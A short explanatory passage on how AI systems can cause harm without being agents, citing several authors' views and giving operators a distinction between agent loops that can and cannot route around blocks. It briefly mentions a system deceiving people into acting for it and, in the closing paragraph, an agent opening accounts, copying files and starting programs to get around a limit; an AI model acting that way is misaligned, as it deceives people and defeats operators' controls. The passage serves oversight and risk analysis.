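A system can also do great damage without being an agent in any sense. A forest fire has no goals but can destroy a town, and a metastable failure can disrupt a computer service for days. Jaeger thinks AI will remain a tool but still wants close attention paid to the harm it can do to human behaviour. Barandiaran and Almendros argue that dismissing language models as simple statistical machines leads people to treat the hype as the main danger and overlook what the models can do. Dung notes that a system with little autonomy could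 still cause catastrophic harm if people used it to kill or suppress others, or if it deceived people into acting for it.

For an operator, the most useful distinction may be between loops that can find another way to continue when blocked and loops that can't. A spending limit or a cut in the load is usually enough to stop a loop that can't. An agent that can open accounts, copy files and start other programs needs further restrictions, because it might get around a limit while pursuing its task.
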